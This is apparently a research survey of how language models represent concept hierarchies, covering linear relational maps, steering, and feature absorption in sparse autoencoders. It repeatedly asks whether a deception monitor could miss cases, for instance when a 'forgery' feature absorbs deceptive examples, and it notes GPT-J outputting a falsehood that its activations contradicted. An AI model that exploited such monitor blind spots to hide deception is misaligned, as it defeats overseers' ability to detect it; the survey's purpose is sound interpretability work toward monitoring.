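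The table for the seven-word tree contains some information about depth, but its strongest pattern, the first eigenvector, gives organism and plant almost the same value, 0.48 and 0.47. The row sums, a simple measure of how widely each word co-occurs, are 3.95 for plant, 3.78 for organism and 2.95 for flower. By this measure, plant would be the most general word, because it has three neighbours and organism has two. The fifth eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1.73, puts the levels in order, with organism at 0.72, plant and animal at 0.05, and the other four words at −0.35. But reversing all the signs gives an equally valid eigenvector, so a researcher would already have to know which end is general.

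The direction that the right-angle test appears to recover comes from WordNet. The test gives different results for a pair and its reverse because the researcher uses WordNet to decide that the list for "animal" includes the mammal words, and not the other way round. Vector length has a similar problem. In the ideal geometry, the more general concept has the shorter vector, but averaging more perpendicular word vectors also produces a shorter vector, whatever the words mean, and the parent's list is always longer. List length can therefore be mistaken for generality, as word frequency could in earlier hypernymy tests.

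A language model may still have information about the direction of is-a relations, since its training text preserves word order and its vectors may encode more than a table of symmetric counts can. But neither splitting into branches nor right angles between vectors estimated from WordNet's lists is evidence that the vectors encode anything more than such a table.

### Where the geometry comes from and whether models use it

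Park and colleagues derived the geometry from what a concept vector should do in steering, while Nava and Wyart derived it from word statistics. Both accounts can be true, because the first describes what follows if suitable vectors exist and the second explains why vectors with roughly this arrangement would exist. Nava and Wyart accept that the arrangement may be useful to a model, even though usefulness did not produce it.

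In one sense, a model always uses the arrangement of its unembedding vectors, because every token's score depends on them. If the final activation moves along the animal vector, animal words become more likely together. It is still unclear whether earlier layers move it that way because they have represented something as an animal, or whether they raise the scores of "dog" and "cat" for separate reasons. The unembedding vectors would have the same geometry in both cases. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between recovering or steering a parent concept and showing that the edit has consistent effects across the wider hierarchy.

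The method also defines concepts narrowly, through single tokens, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player and "white lie" as a deception. The critique of Park and colleagues raises the same problem with sycophancy and truthfulness, which no obvious list of output words defines. A researcher could build a deception vector from words such as "fraud", "hoax" and "forgery", and it might well pass the right-angle test, since such words probably occur near one another. But adding the vector would make the model more likely to write those words next. A model that is lying would probably not write "hoax", so the vector could fail to detect lying.

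## Parent-category directions in the middle layers, and whether models use them, 2024–2026

Researchers turned to activations in the middle layers to find out whether a model represents categories before it outputs a word. There they could also study names that span several tokens. Their main method came from research on how models recall facts.

### Approximating a relation with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". They took two vectors from the model's run. One was the activation s at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the other was the last-layer activation o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation between them is nonlinear, but they approximated it for the whole relation with a linear relational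 embedding:

o ≈ Ws + b

Hernandez and colleagues derived the matrix W from the model's own computation, without training it. They started from the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of o changes after a tiny change in each coordinate of s. They averaged the Jacobians for eight examples of a relation to get W, and set b to the average remainder. They then scaled W up, by a factor of 2.25 for GPT-J, because the average underestimated how much o changes.

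"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested whether a linear map could predict a model's answers from its activations for the subject. It covered 47 relations, including an is-a relation called "object superclass". For almost half of the relations, the map chose the same first token as the model for more than 60 percent of new subjects. It failed on some relations that the model knew well. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time.

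Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, trace such differences largely to the subject's representation. They gave OLMo-3-7B prompts of the form "France is known for" and used Jacobians to see which words the subject's activation favoured. A linear map worked better for a relation when the model's answer to a separate question about that relation ranked higher among those words (rank correlation 0.74 over 28 relations). For example, countries' activations often favoured their capitals, while people's activations rarely favoured their fathers' names.

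Relations with few possible answers were an exception. The map for the gender of a name worked well, even though gender is not usually what a person is best known for. A category with few alternatives may be just as easy to read from an activation, even if it is not prominent there.

### Turning the map into category directions

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) looked for a direction for "located in France" that would respond to Paris but not to Berlin. They inverted W, the map from subject activations to object activations, to get from the vector for "France" back to the kind of subject activation that leads to it. Averaging over all the tokens of the object's name and taking its activation from a layer before the last made the directions more accurate.

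An exact inverse works badly because it amplifies noise in the dimensions that W shrinks. For example, suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.01, and two objects differ by (1, 0.02), where the 0.02 is noise. The exact inverse turns this difference into (0.5, 2), so the noise dominates. A low-rank inverse keeps only the dimensions that W transmits most strongly and gives (0.5, 0). For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the best rank was about 200 out of 4,096.

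On that model, the directions identified the right object 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a linear support vector machine (SVM). When Chanin and colleagues subtracted one object's direction and added another's, the model preferred the new object in 78 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for the SVM's directions.

Surprisingly, accuracy was lower when they estimated W from a single example with the same object as the direction they were building (0.31) than from one with a different object (0.69). They could not explain this difference. If it holds more widely, a researcher should not estimate the map for deception from examples of deception alone.

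### Linear Hierarchical Encoding

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* extends this method to whole hierarchies, under the name Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). It fits a separate map for each domain and each step up the hierarchy, such as from city to country. On Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure is:

1. Ask the model for the parent of a child such as Tokyo, and take the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in layer 12 of 32.
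2. Average the activations over the tokens of the parent, "Japan", in layer 21. Call this vector o.
3. Compute the Jacobian from the first vector to the second, and average over eight child–parent pairs to get W and b.
4. Compute W†, a low-rank inverse of W.
5. For each parent, average W†(o − b) over its examples and scale the result to length 1. This is the parent's direction.

LHE identifies a child's parent by taking the inner product of the child's activation with each parent direction and picking the parent with the largest result. To steer Paris from France to Germany, it edits the activation of "Paris" at every layer, subtracting the France direction and adding the Germany direction. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

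The study tested two Llama and two Qwen3 models on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using only pairs that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. It also held out whole subtrees, which shows whether a map works in a new part of the hierarchy. For locations, it fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. But the direction for Japan is still an average over examples labelled "Japan", so the method cannot discover a category that nobody has labelled.

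Of these hierarchies, the organisms are the closest to ordinary hypernymy, the is-a relation between kinds, with chains such as dolphin, cetacean and mammal. Others involve different relations. A city is part of a country, and Lionel Messi is an instance of a soccer player.

### How well the directions work

These are the averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source of the parent directions | Parent identified | Steering succeeded |
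|---|---|---|
| Average activation of the parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The SVM cannot predict labels it has never seen, so it trained on part of the test data, which gave it an advantage. LHE still identified more parents in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and steered best in 18 of them.

As a control, the study gave every test child a wrong parent from the same level of the hierarchy. Accuracy across the four models fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02. LHE therefore did more than distinguish children from parents. But a large drop was inevitable, because a method that picks the true parent 75 percent of the time can pick the wrong one assigned here at most 25 percent of the time.

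The candidates all came from the same level, so LHE could not succeed just by favouring general words, as the classifiers that accepted a rifle as an animal had done. However, every child had a parent among the candidates, and the researchers had already decided which level was more general, so LHE only had to find the candidate most closely related to the child. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore shows that activations contain information about category membership, but not that the model represents the relation as inclusion.

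For steering, the control replaced each edit with a random vector of the same length. Success on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.0014, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as its size. But a success means only that the new parent ranked above the old one. In a related test that ranked all the answer choices, the intended parent came first in 31 percent of cases after the edit, up from 1 percent before. The edits also made 21 percent of the model's correct answers about children of a third parent wrong, compared with 19 percent for the SVM's edits.

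Accuracy and steering success both peaked when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 dimensions. These peaks come from a sweep on the test data, but the settings chosen beforehand on separate data were similar, at 128 to 256. Each map therefore seems to need a couple of hundred dimensions, which is far more than the one needed for a single "is-a" direction but a small part of the 4,096 available.

### One map or several

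In 2014, Fu and colleagues had needed a separate matrix for each cluster of hyponym–hypernym pairs. LHE raises the same question for activations, and the answer depends on the model:

| Maps fitted | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Steering, Llama 3.1 8B | Steering, Llama 3.2 3B | Steering, Qwen3 8B | Steering, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
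| One per level | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| One per domain | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| One per domain and level | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, using a separate map for each domain greatly improved steering, much as Fu and colleagues would have expected. On the other three models, a single map worked almost as well, even though its training examples had not gone through the multiple-choice filter.

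The single map was fitted on examples from every domain. When a map fitted on one domain was applied to another, accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B often stayed fairly high, but steering success fell sharply. For some pairs of domains, steering almost never worked. A map fitted on forged documents might therefore help identify categories of spoken lies without giving directions that change the model's output about them. Including a few examples of each kind of deception could matter more than fitting a separate map for each.

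The study also argues that the domains have a similar internal organisation, although they occupy different subspaces. It compared the shapes formed by each domain's parent directions using persistent homology, which tracks how clusters merge and loops form as the points expand into balls. The average distance between shapes was 1.88 for two domains and 4.87 for a domain and a baseline such as nouns from film reviews. But the parent directions had gone through the inverse map, while the baseline nouns were represented by ordinary activations, so the extra step may explain some of the similarity between domains.

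### Edits that reach higher ancestors

If a model represents a hierarchy, changing a child's parent should also make the model's answers about higher levels match the new parent. For example, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also move it to Western Europe and Europe, while moving it to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking about each level separately. In one successful case, an edit moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. For locations, when an edit was supposed to leave higher levels unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer 85 percent of the time.

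The next table covers edits on Llama 3.1 8B that should have changed both the parent and the grandparent:

| Domain | Children tested | Parent changed | Grandparent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 361 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 250 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| People | 28 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Organisations | 40 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Organisms | 55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Organisms gave the best results, which is encouraging because they form the clearest is-a hierarchy. But in every domain the grandparent changed more often than the parent, although the edit targeted the parent. For people, the grandparent changed 71 percent of the time and the parent 4 percent. An edit from baseball player to physicist might make the model rank "scientist" above "athlete" while it still ranks "baseball player" above "physicist". In such a case, the model can't have derived the new grandparent from the new parent,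 because it still ranked the old parent higher.

A simpler explanation is that the direction for physicist contains much of what scientists have in common, so adding it pushes the answer towards "scientist" directly. Related directions have this effect even without a hierarchy. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, steered words along 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Steering on one scale also changed the model's ratings on others, in proportion to the cosine between the scales' directions. For example, an edit towards "beautiful" could make a model rate a piano as softer, even though beauty isn't a kind of softness. To show that the effect follows the hierarchy, researchers would need to compare ancestor categories with other categories whose directions are equally similar to the edit.

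Across all five domains, Llama 3.1 8B's answer changed as intended in 35 percent of the 4,035 cases where an edit should have changed it. In 86 percent of the failures, its top answer stayed the same. For example, it still placed Tokyo in Japan after an edit towards France. Success was slightly more common for pairs whose Wikipedia pages had more views, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.22 across the four models. Frequency therefore has some influence here too, but much less than in the early inclusion measures.

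### When parents are readable but steering is weak

Qwen3 14B shows the largest gap between identifying a category in the activations and changing it by steering. For organisms, LHE identified the parent category with 76 percent accuracy, but steering succeeded only 12 percent of the time. Across all domains, accuracy was 74 percent and steering success was 35 percent. One interpretation is that the model's activations contain the category but its answers depend on something else.

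Hernandez and colleagues found a clear case in GPT-J of a model having information that its output contradicted. They stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had the model complete the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's first choice on only 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts. But when they applied the linear map for the relation to the activations at the subject's name, the true answer came first 54 percent of the time.

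Weak steering may also result from editing the wrong layers. LHE reads the child's activation at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, but editing only layers 12 to 21 succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for layers 1 to 10 and 56 percent for all layers. By layer 12, the model may already have copied the relevant information from the child's name to later tokens, so changing the activation at the name would have little effect. The best layer for monitoring a concept may therefore be a poor one for steering it.

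Steering success also depends on the prompt. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions. With plain sentences such as "a dolphin is a", average steering success rose from 0.56 to 0.80 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.47 to 0.72 on Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 14B, success for organisms rose from 0.15 to 0.54 even with the crude directions made by averaging the activations of child concepts, so at least part of that model's resistance to steering came from the question format.

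Larger models may also be harder to steer in general. Kozlowski and Boutyline found weaker effects in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion, even on the scale they were steering. In the LHE study, training two Llama models to follow instructions also lowered steering success, by 0.07 to 0.10, and accuracy by 0.04 or 0.05. A successful edit is good evidence that a direction can affect the output, but a model may still use the concept when an edit fails.

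### Attributes as half-spaces

LHE starts from labelled parents. Xiong's lattice hypothesis instead builds categories from attributes. An attribute such as "can fly" has a direction d and a threshold τ, and a thing with vector x has the attribute if:

d · x ≥ τ

The points that pass this test form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where the attributes' half-spaces overlap. If "bird" requires feathers and egg-laying, and "eagle" also requires hunting, the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird".

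Xiong proves that the resulting table of things and attributes forms a lattice, in which any two concepts have a closest common parent and a closest common subconcept. Xiong notes in the proof that this result is standard once the table is fixed. It holds for any yes-or-no table, including one made with random directions and thresholds, so evidence about language models has to come from the experiments.

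The first experiment tested whether the half-spaces match the attributes that GPT-4o had assigned to each concept. On Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 82.5 for animals, 71.5 for events and 75.0 for cognition, where random directions scored between 45 and 50. The second used the inclusion score to predict is-a links from WordNet:

| F1 for is-a links | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
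| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simpler baseline | 66.7 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 56.8 |

The score measures inclusion of attributes, since A falls under B if A has the attributes that B emphasises. In practice, it depends less on matching particular attributes than the formula suggests. Xiong scales each concept's profile to length 1, so with 100 attributes a typical value is about 0.1. The two functions in the formula are almost straight lines over so small a range, and the score reduces to roughly:

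Inclusion(A under B) ≈ ½ + [A's total + 0.72 × cos(A, B)] / (4 × number of attributes)

A's total is the sum of its attribute values and doesn't depend on B, and the cosine is the same in both directions. The score therefore adds a measure of how specific A is to a measure of how closely A and B are related. Between two concepts, it always treats the one with the larger total as more specific. Siblings could also get high scores, because their profiles are similar. High F1 on WordNet links is therefore possible even if the model encodes relatedness and generality but not inclusion.

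Xiong's formulas for combining two concepts also show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of inclusion. If dogs have lungs and fur, and sparrows have lungs and feathers, their common parent has only the shared attribute, lungs. A common subconcept would need lungs, fur and feathers. So the parent should take the smaller of the two values for each attribute, and the subconcept the larger. The paper's graded formulas do the reverse, which would be right if the columns represented cases instead of attributes.

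These experiments used last-layer activations for words without surrounding text and included no steering. They complement LHE by suggesting what a category might consist of, but they provide no evidence about the middle layers or what the model uses.

### Abstract categories and deception

Scores were lower on events and cognition, the domains closest to deception, so the results may not carry over to deception. LHE's results were also weakest in its most abstract domain, research topics, which had the lowest accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B (0.52) and the least successful steering (0.33).

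The labels may be part of the cause. Llama 3.1 8B chose the listed parent for 90 percent of the cities and other places at the lowest level of the hierarchy, but for only 44 percent of the research topics there. The model may not have learned those fields well, or the official classification may be one of several reasonable ones. GPT-4o's attribute judgments may also be less reliable for events and cognition than for animals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attribute directions beat the simpler baseline by 12.8 points for cognition and 10.4 for animals, so they were at least as useful for abstract concepts.

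Context is another possible explanation. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) placed about 1,000 words in prompts that emphasised their category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge about them. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.41 in absolute value across four models and three depths. Deception is abstract, so a direction for it estimated from one kind of sentence might fit other contexts less well than a direction for dog would. Researchers can reduce this risk by collecting examples from many contexts, and measure it by holding out whole kinds of deception, as LHE holds out continents.

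Both linear relational methods also assume that a named subject has a single parent. A forged invoice has several, so choosing only the parent with the largest inner product would discard correct answers. A text can also describe someone secretly changing the total on an invoice without using a phrase like "forged invoice". There is then no obvious token at which to read the child's activation, and no sentence for the model to complete with "deception". Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that concepts outside the subject–relation–object form would require a different technique or an adaptation of theirs.

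## General concepts in sparse autoencoder features, 2023–2026

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a named subject or a labelled parent concept. If a language model represents deception in general, one of the SAE's features might correspond to it and activate even on text that never uses the word. But training the SAE to keep few features active also encourages it to break up general concepts that have more specific ones under them.

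### Why sparsity works against general features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and most strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

loss = ‖activation − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

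A larger λ leads to fewer active features. Instead of using this penalty, TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of features active on each input, such as the 64 strongest.

Suppose the activation for "short" is p + c, where p stands for "starts with S", c stands for everything else about the word, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. An SAE with separate features for p and c has to activate both at a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single "short" feature whose vector is p + c can reconstruct the activation equally well for a penalty of only λ. (If every feature's vector must have length 1, the penalty is 1.41λ, which is still lower than 2λ.) The "starts with S" feature then has to be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include p twice.

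Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that each step towards this solution lowers the penalty. Let δ be the share of p that has moved into the vector for "short". On "short", the general feature then has a strength of 1 − δ and the specific one a strength of 1, and the reconstruction is still perfect:

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The average penalty, leaving out λ, is:

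P(general and specific) × (2 − δ) + P(general only)

If the general concept is present in 25 percent of activations and the specific one in 5 percent, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Reconstruction error stays at zero throughout, so nothing offsets this decrease.

The proof assumes inclusion of cases, meaning that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one concept could occur only with a second, more general one, the general concept's feature did not activate on cases of the specific concept. The effect was weaker but still present when the specific concept occurred alone 5 percent of the time. The general feature then had a strength of 1.00 when the general concept occurred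 by itself and 0.67 when the specific concept was also present.

### The "starts with S" feature

To look for this in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a general concept whose cases nobody disputes, so they chose first letters. They asked Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to name the first letter of a word, and recorded the activation at that word. They then compared public SAEs for the model with linear probes trained to predict the letter.

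Sometimes the SAE divided a letter between features. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, one feature fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. It causes little trouble once a researcher has found all the parts, because together they still cover the general concept.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of them but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed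 a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues then set features to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. On "short", feature 1085 had by far the largest effect, which disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the feature's vector. The SAE's output therefore still contained the information that "short" starts with S, and the model was using it, but it came from a feature whose natural label is "short".

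The absorption rate includes only cases where the probe was right, all the main features for the letter were inactive, and one other feature clearly had the largest effect. This leaves out cases where several features together represent the letter or the main feature fires weakly, so the rate is probably too low. Absorption still appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs, and no SAE feature performed as well as the probes. The method stops working after layer 17 because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

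Features for ordinary concepts can have the same gaps. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

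Researchers can't detect absorption from the texts they read to name a feature, because those texts activate the feature and the absorbed cases don't. A feature that appears to represent deception could activate on lies, hoaxes and staged photographs but not on any forged invoice, because a "forgery" feature activates on those instead.

### When the general feature replaces the specific ones

Sparsity can also favour dropping the specific features. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out when the benefit of this outweighs the drawback. They consider a family such as fruit, with members apple, banana and pear. Each member's vector is v + αr, where v is a direction shared by all members, r is a perpendicular direction specific to that member, and α measures how much the members differ. If k members are present at once, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their r directions.

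An SAE could use one feature for each member that is present, or a single feature for v. The penalty in this model is λ for every active feature, whatever its strength. The last three columns give the total cost when α² is 0.5 and k is 3:

| | Error | Penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per member | 0 | λk | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| One feature for the family | α²k | λ | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 |

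The two costs are equal when α²k + λ = λk, which gives the threshold:

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

For these values, the threshold is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Above it, the single family feature gives a lower loss. The threshold is lower when the members resemble each other more or when more of them are present. With only one member present, the family feature never gives a lower loss, because both options use one feature and only the specific one reconstructs the activation exactly.

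*A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues) and *HiPACE* (Zhang and colleagues) use "absorption" to mean nearly opposite things. In *A is for Absorption*, a specific feature takes over some cases of the general one, while in *HiPACE*, the general feature replaces the specific ones. The first kind would make a monitor for deception miss cases. The second might only stop it from distinguishing forgery from lying.

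A test of the theory used SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, the test measured how much better the SAE's vectors matched the shared direction than the members' own directions. The theory predicts a negative correlation between a family's threshold and this gap. On families not used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11, after controlling for family size. Groups of randomly chosen siblings did not reproduce these correlations.

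This was not the test they had registered in advance. That test used the feature that fired most strongly on each word, and it found a correlation of +0.41, when supporting the theory required −0.6 or lower. They traced the result largely to family size, developed the new measure on 50 families, and finalized it before looking at the others. The measure uses a different kind of shared direction in each layer, and the controls do not match words by frequency.

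The test also matches the theory only loosely. In the theory, the threshold depends on how many members are present at once, but the test used the number of members in the family instead, and a sentence about an apple may mention no other fruit. For a given family size, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the members' activations differ, which could directly affect the measured gap. Adding the family direction in layer 6 made the model slightly favour the category's name, but adding a member's direction had the same median effect, so steering did not distinguish the general direction either.

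### Co-activation as an inclusion measure

The usual way to look for a hierarchy among features is to check how often the parent fires when the child does:

P(parent active | child active) = tokens on which both fire / tokens on which the child fires

This score is Weeds precision with tokens in place of contexts and every token weighted equally. Weeds precision is the share of one word's contexts that also occur with another word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to evaluate hierarchies. To build them, it uses the weighted form of Weeds precision, which weights each input by how strongly the child feature activates.

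The frequency confound therefore returns. In this invented example, a "dog" feature fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million:

| Candidate parent | Tokens on which it fires | Of these, shared with "dog" | Score | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 20,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| A feature active on almost everything | 950,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The meaningless feature gets a higher score than "animal". Grandien and colleagues ran into this problem and removed features with too many children, because many of these were always active and meant nothing. This removes the extreme cases, but a feature that fires on a third of all tokens still has an advantage over one that fires on a hundredth. Dividing the score by the parent's overall firing rate gives 45 for "animal" and 1 for the meaningless feature.

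Firing rates also determine the direction of the is-a relation, as word totals did for ClarkeDE, so the feature that fires on fewer tokens always looks like the child. A true parent must fire at least as often as its child, but many unrelated features also fire that often.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs. A feature detects the concept if it fires on all of those inputs, and separates it if it also fires on no others. A feature that is always active therefore detects every concept but separates none. Feature 6510 does not quite detect "starts with S", because it does not fire on "short".

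Absorption can instead make the score too low. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, but the "starts with S" feature does not fire on it, so the score is 0 despite a perfect is-a link. The decoder vectors may still preserve the link, because the vector for "short" contains p as well as c. In the terms used for word lists and attribute tables, absorption removes the inclusion of cases from the firing pattern but leaves the inclusion of attributes in the decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this mismatch between encoder and decoder to recover hierarchies, although other things could also cause the mismatch.

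A high score that beats chance doesn't establish an is-a relation. Grandien and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, under which "tennis racket" can be a child of "tennis" even though a racket is not a kind of tennis.

### Training SAEs to keep general features

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by changing the training objective. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five nested sizes. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and a feature for the word "short" is not. If "starts with S" did not activate on "short", the first 2,048 features would reconstruct the activation less accurately. This reasoning does not apply when both features are among the first 2,048.

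They compared this design with a similar SAE without nesting on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an average of 40 active features per token. Nesting reduced the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of features needed for each first letter from three to one. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70 percent of the variance explained instead of 72, and training took about 50 percent longer.

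The scores come from SAEBench, a set of standard SAE tests, and are not directly comparable with Chanin and colleagues' rates. SAEBench measures how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction instead of setting features to zero, as Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) explain in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. Both methods use first letters, so the improvement may be different for a concept like deception. Nesting also does not make a particular general feature dependable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the same features may not recur in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

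Nesting could also encourage the kind of absorption described in *HiPACE*. Once a family feature is in place, adding a member's own feature reduces the error by α² and adds a penalty of λ. Zhang and colleagues argue that the value of λ above which the member's feature is left out therefore falls from α²k/(k − 1) to α², or from 0.75 to 0.5 in the fruit example. This happens only if the smallest dictionary learns the family direction.

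The architecture of a hierarchical SAE has separate levels for general and specific features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on Park and colleagues' finding that the vector for a specific category is the general category's vector plus another vector. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 lower-level features. Only one of these can be active at a time, and only when its top-level feature is active.

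Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE, had less absorption on the first-letter test, and had fewer separate features for the same thing in different languages. When they compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence with the eight strongest for its French translation, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

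The paper's evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful consists of examples. One top-level feature responds to marriage, with lower-level features for engagement and divorce. Another responds to the Bay Area, with a lower-level feature for Stanford. These groupings make sense, but they are not is-a relations, since divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. Measuring co-activation can't test the groupings, because the design guarantees that a parent is active whenever one of its children is.

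In 2025, Costa and colleagues used a procedure called matching pursuit to choose which features in an SAE represent an activation. It selects the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. Choosing features in sequence could let broad ones account for most of an activation and later ones add detail. On image data, Grandien and colleagues found that this SAE left 6.1 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.0 percent for a TopK SAE. However, subtracting one feature's contribution makes similar features less likely to be selected afterwards, so a parent feature and its child may rarely fire together.

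### Comparing six designs on images

Before 2026, each new design came with its own tests. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements for a hierarchy of features, partly from older research on taxonomies, and a measure for each:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | how alike the inputs are on which a feature fires |
| Hierarchical abstractness | whether the child's inputs are more alike than the parent's |
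| Sibling similarity | how alike the strongest inputs of one parent's children are |
| Activation implication | how often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | how often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child |

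They applied these to six kinds of SAE: TopK, hierarchical, matching-pursuit, two Matryoshka designs, and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of features. One Matryoshka design had nested dictionaries, like Bussmann and colleagues' version. The other had to reconstruct the input with 64 active features, with 128, and so on.

All the data were images, so the results may not hold for text. The SAEs learned from the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the activations of Gemma-4 E2B on pieces of images. Except in the hierarchical SAE, where the links are fixed, Grandien and colleagues linked two features if their weighted co-activation score was at least 0.9. These are the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, with roughly 6,140 features in each SAE:

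| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

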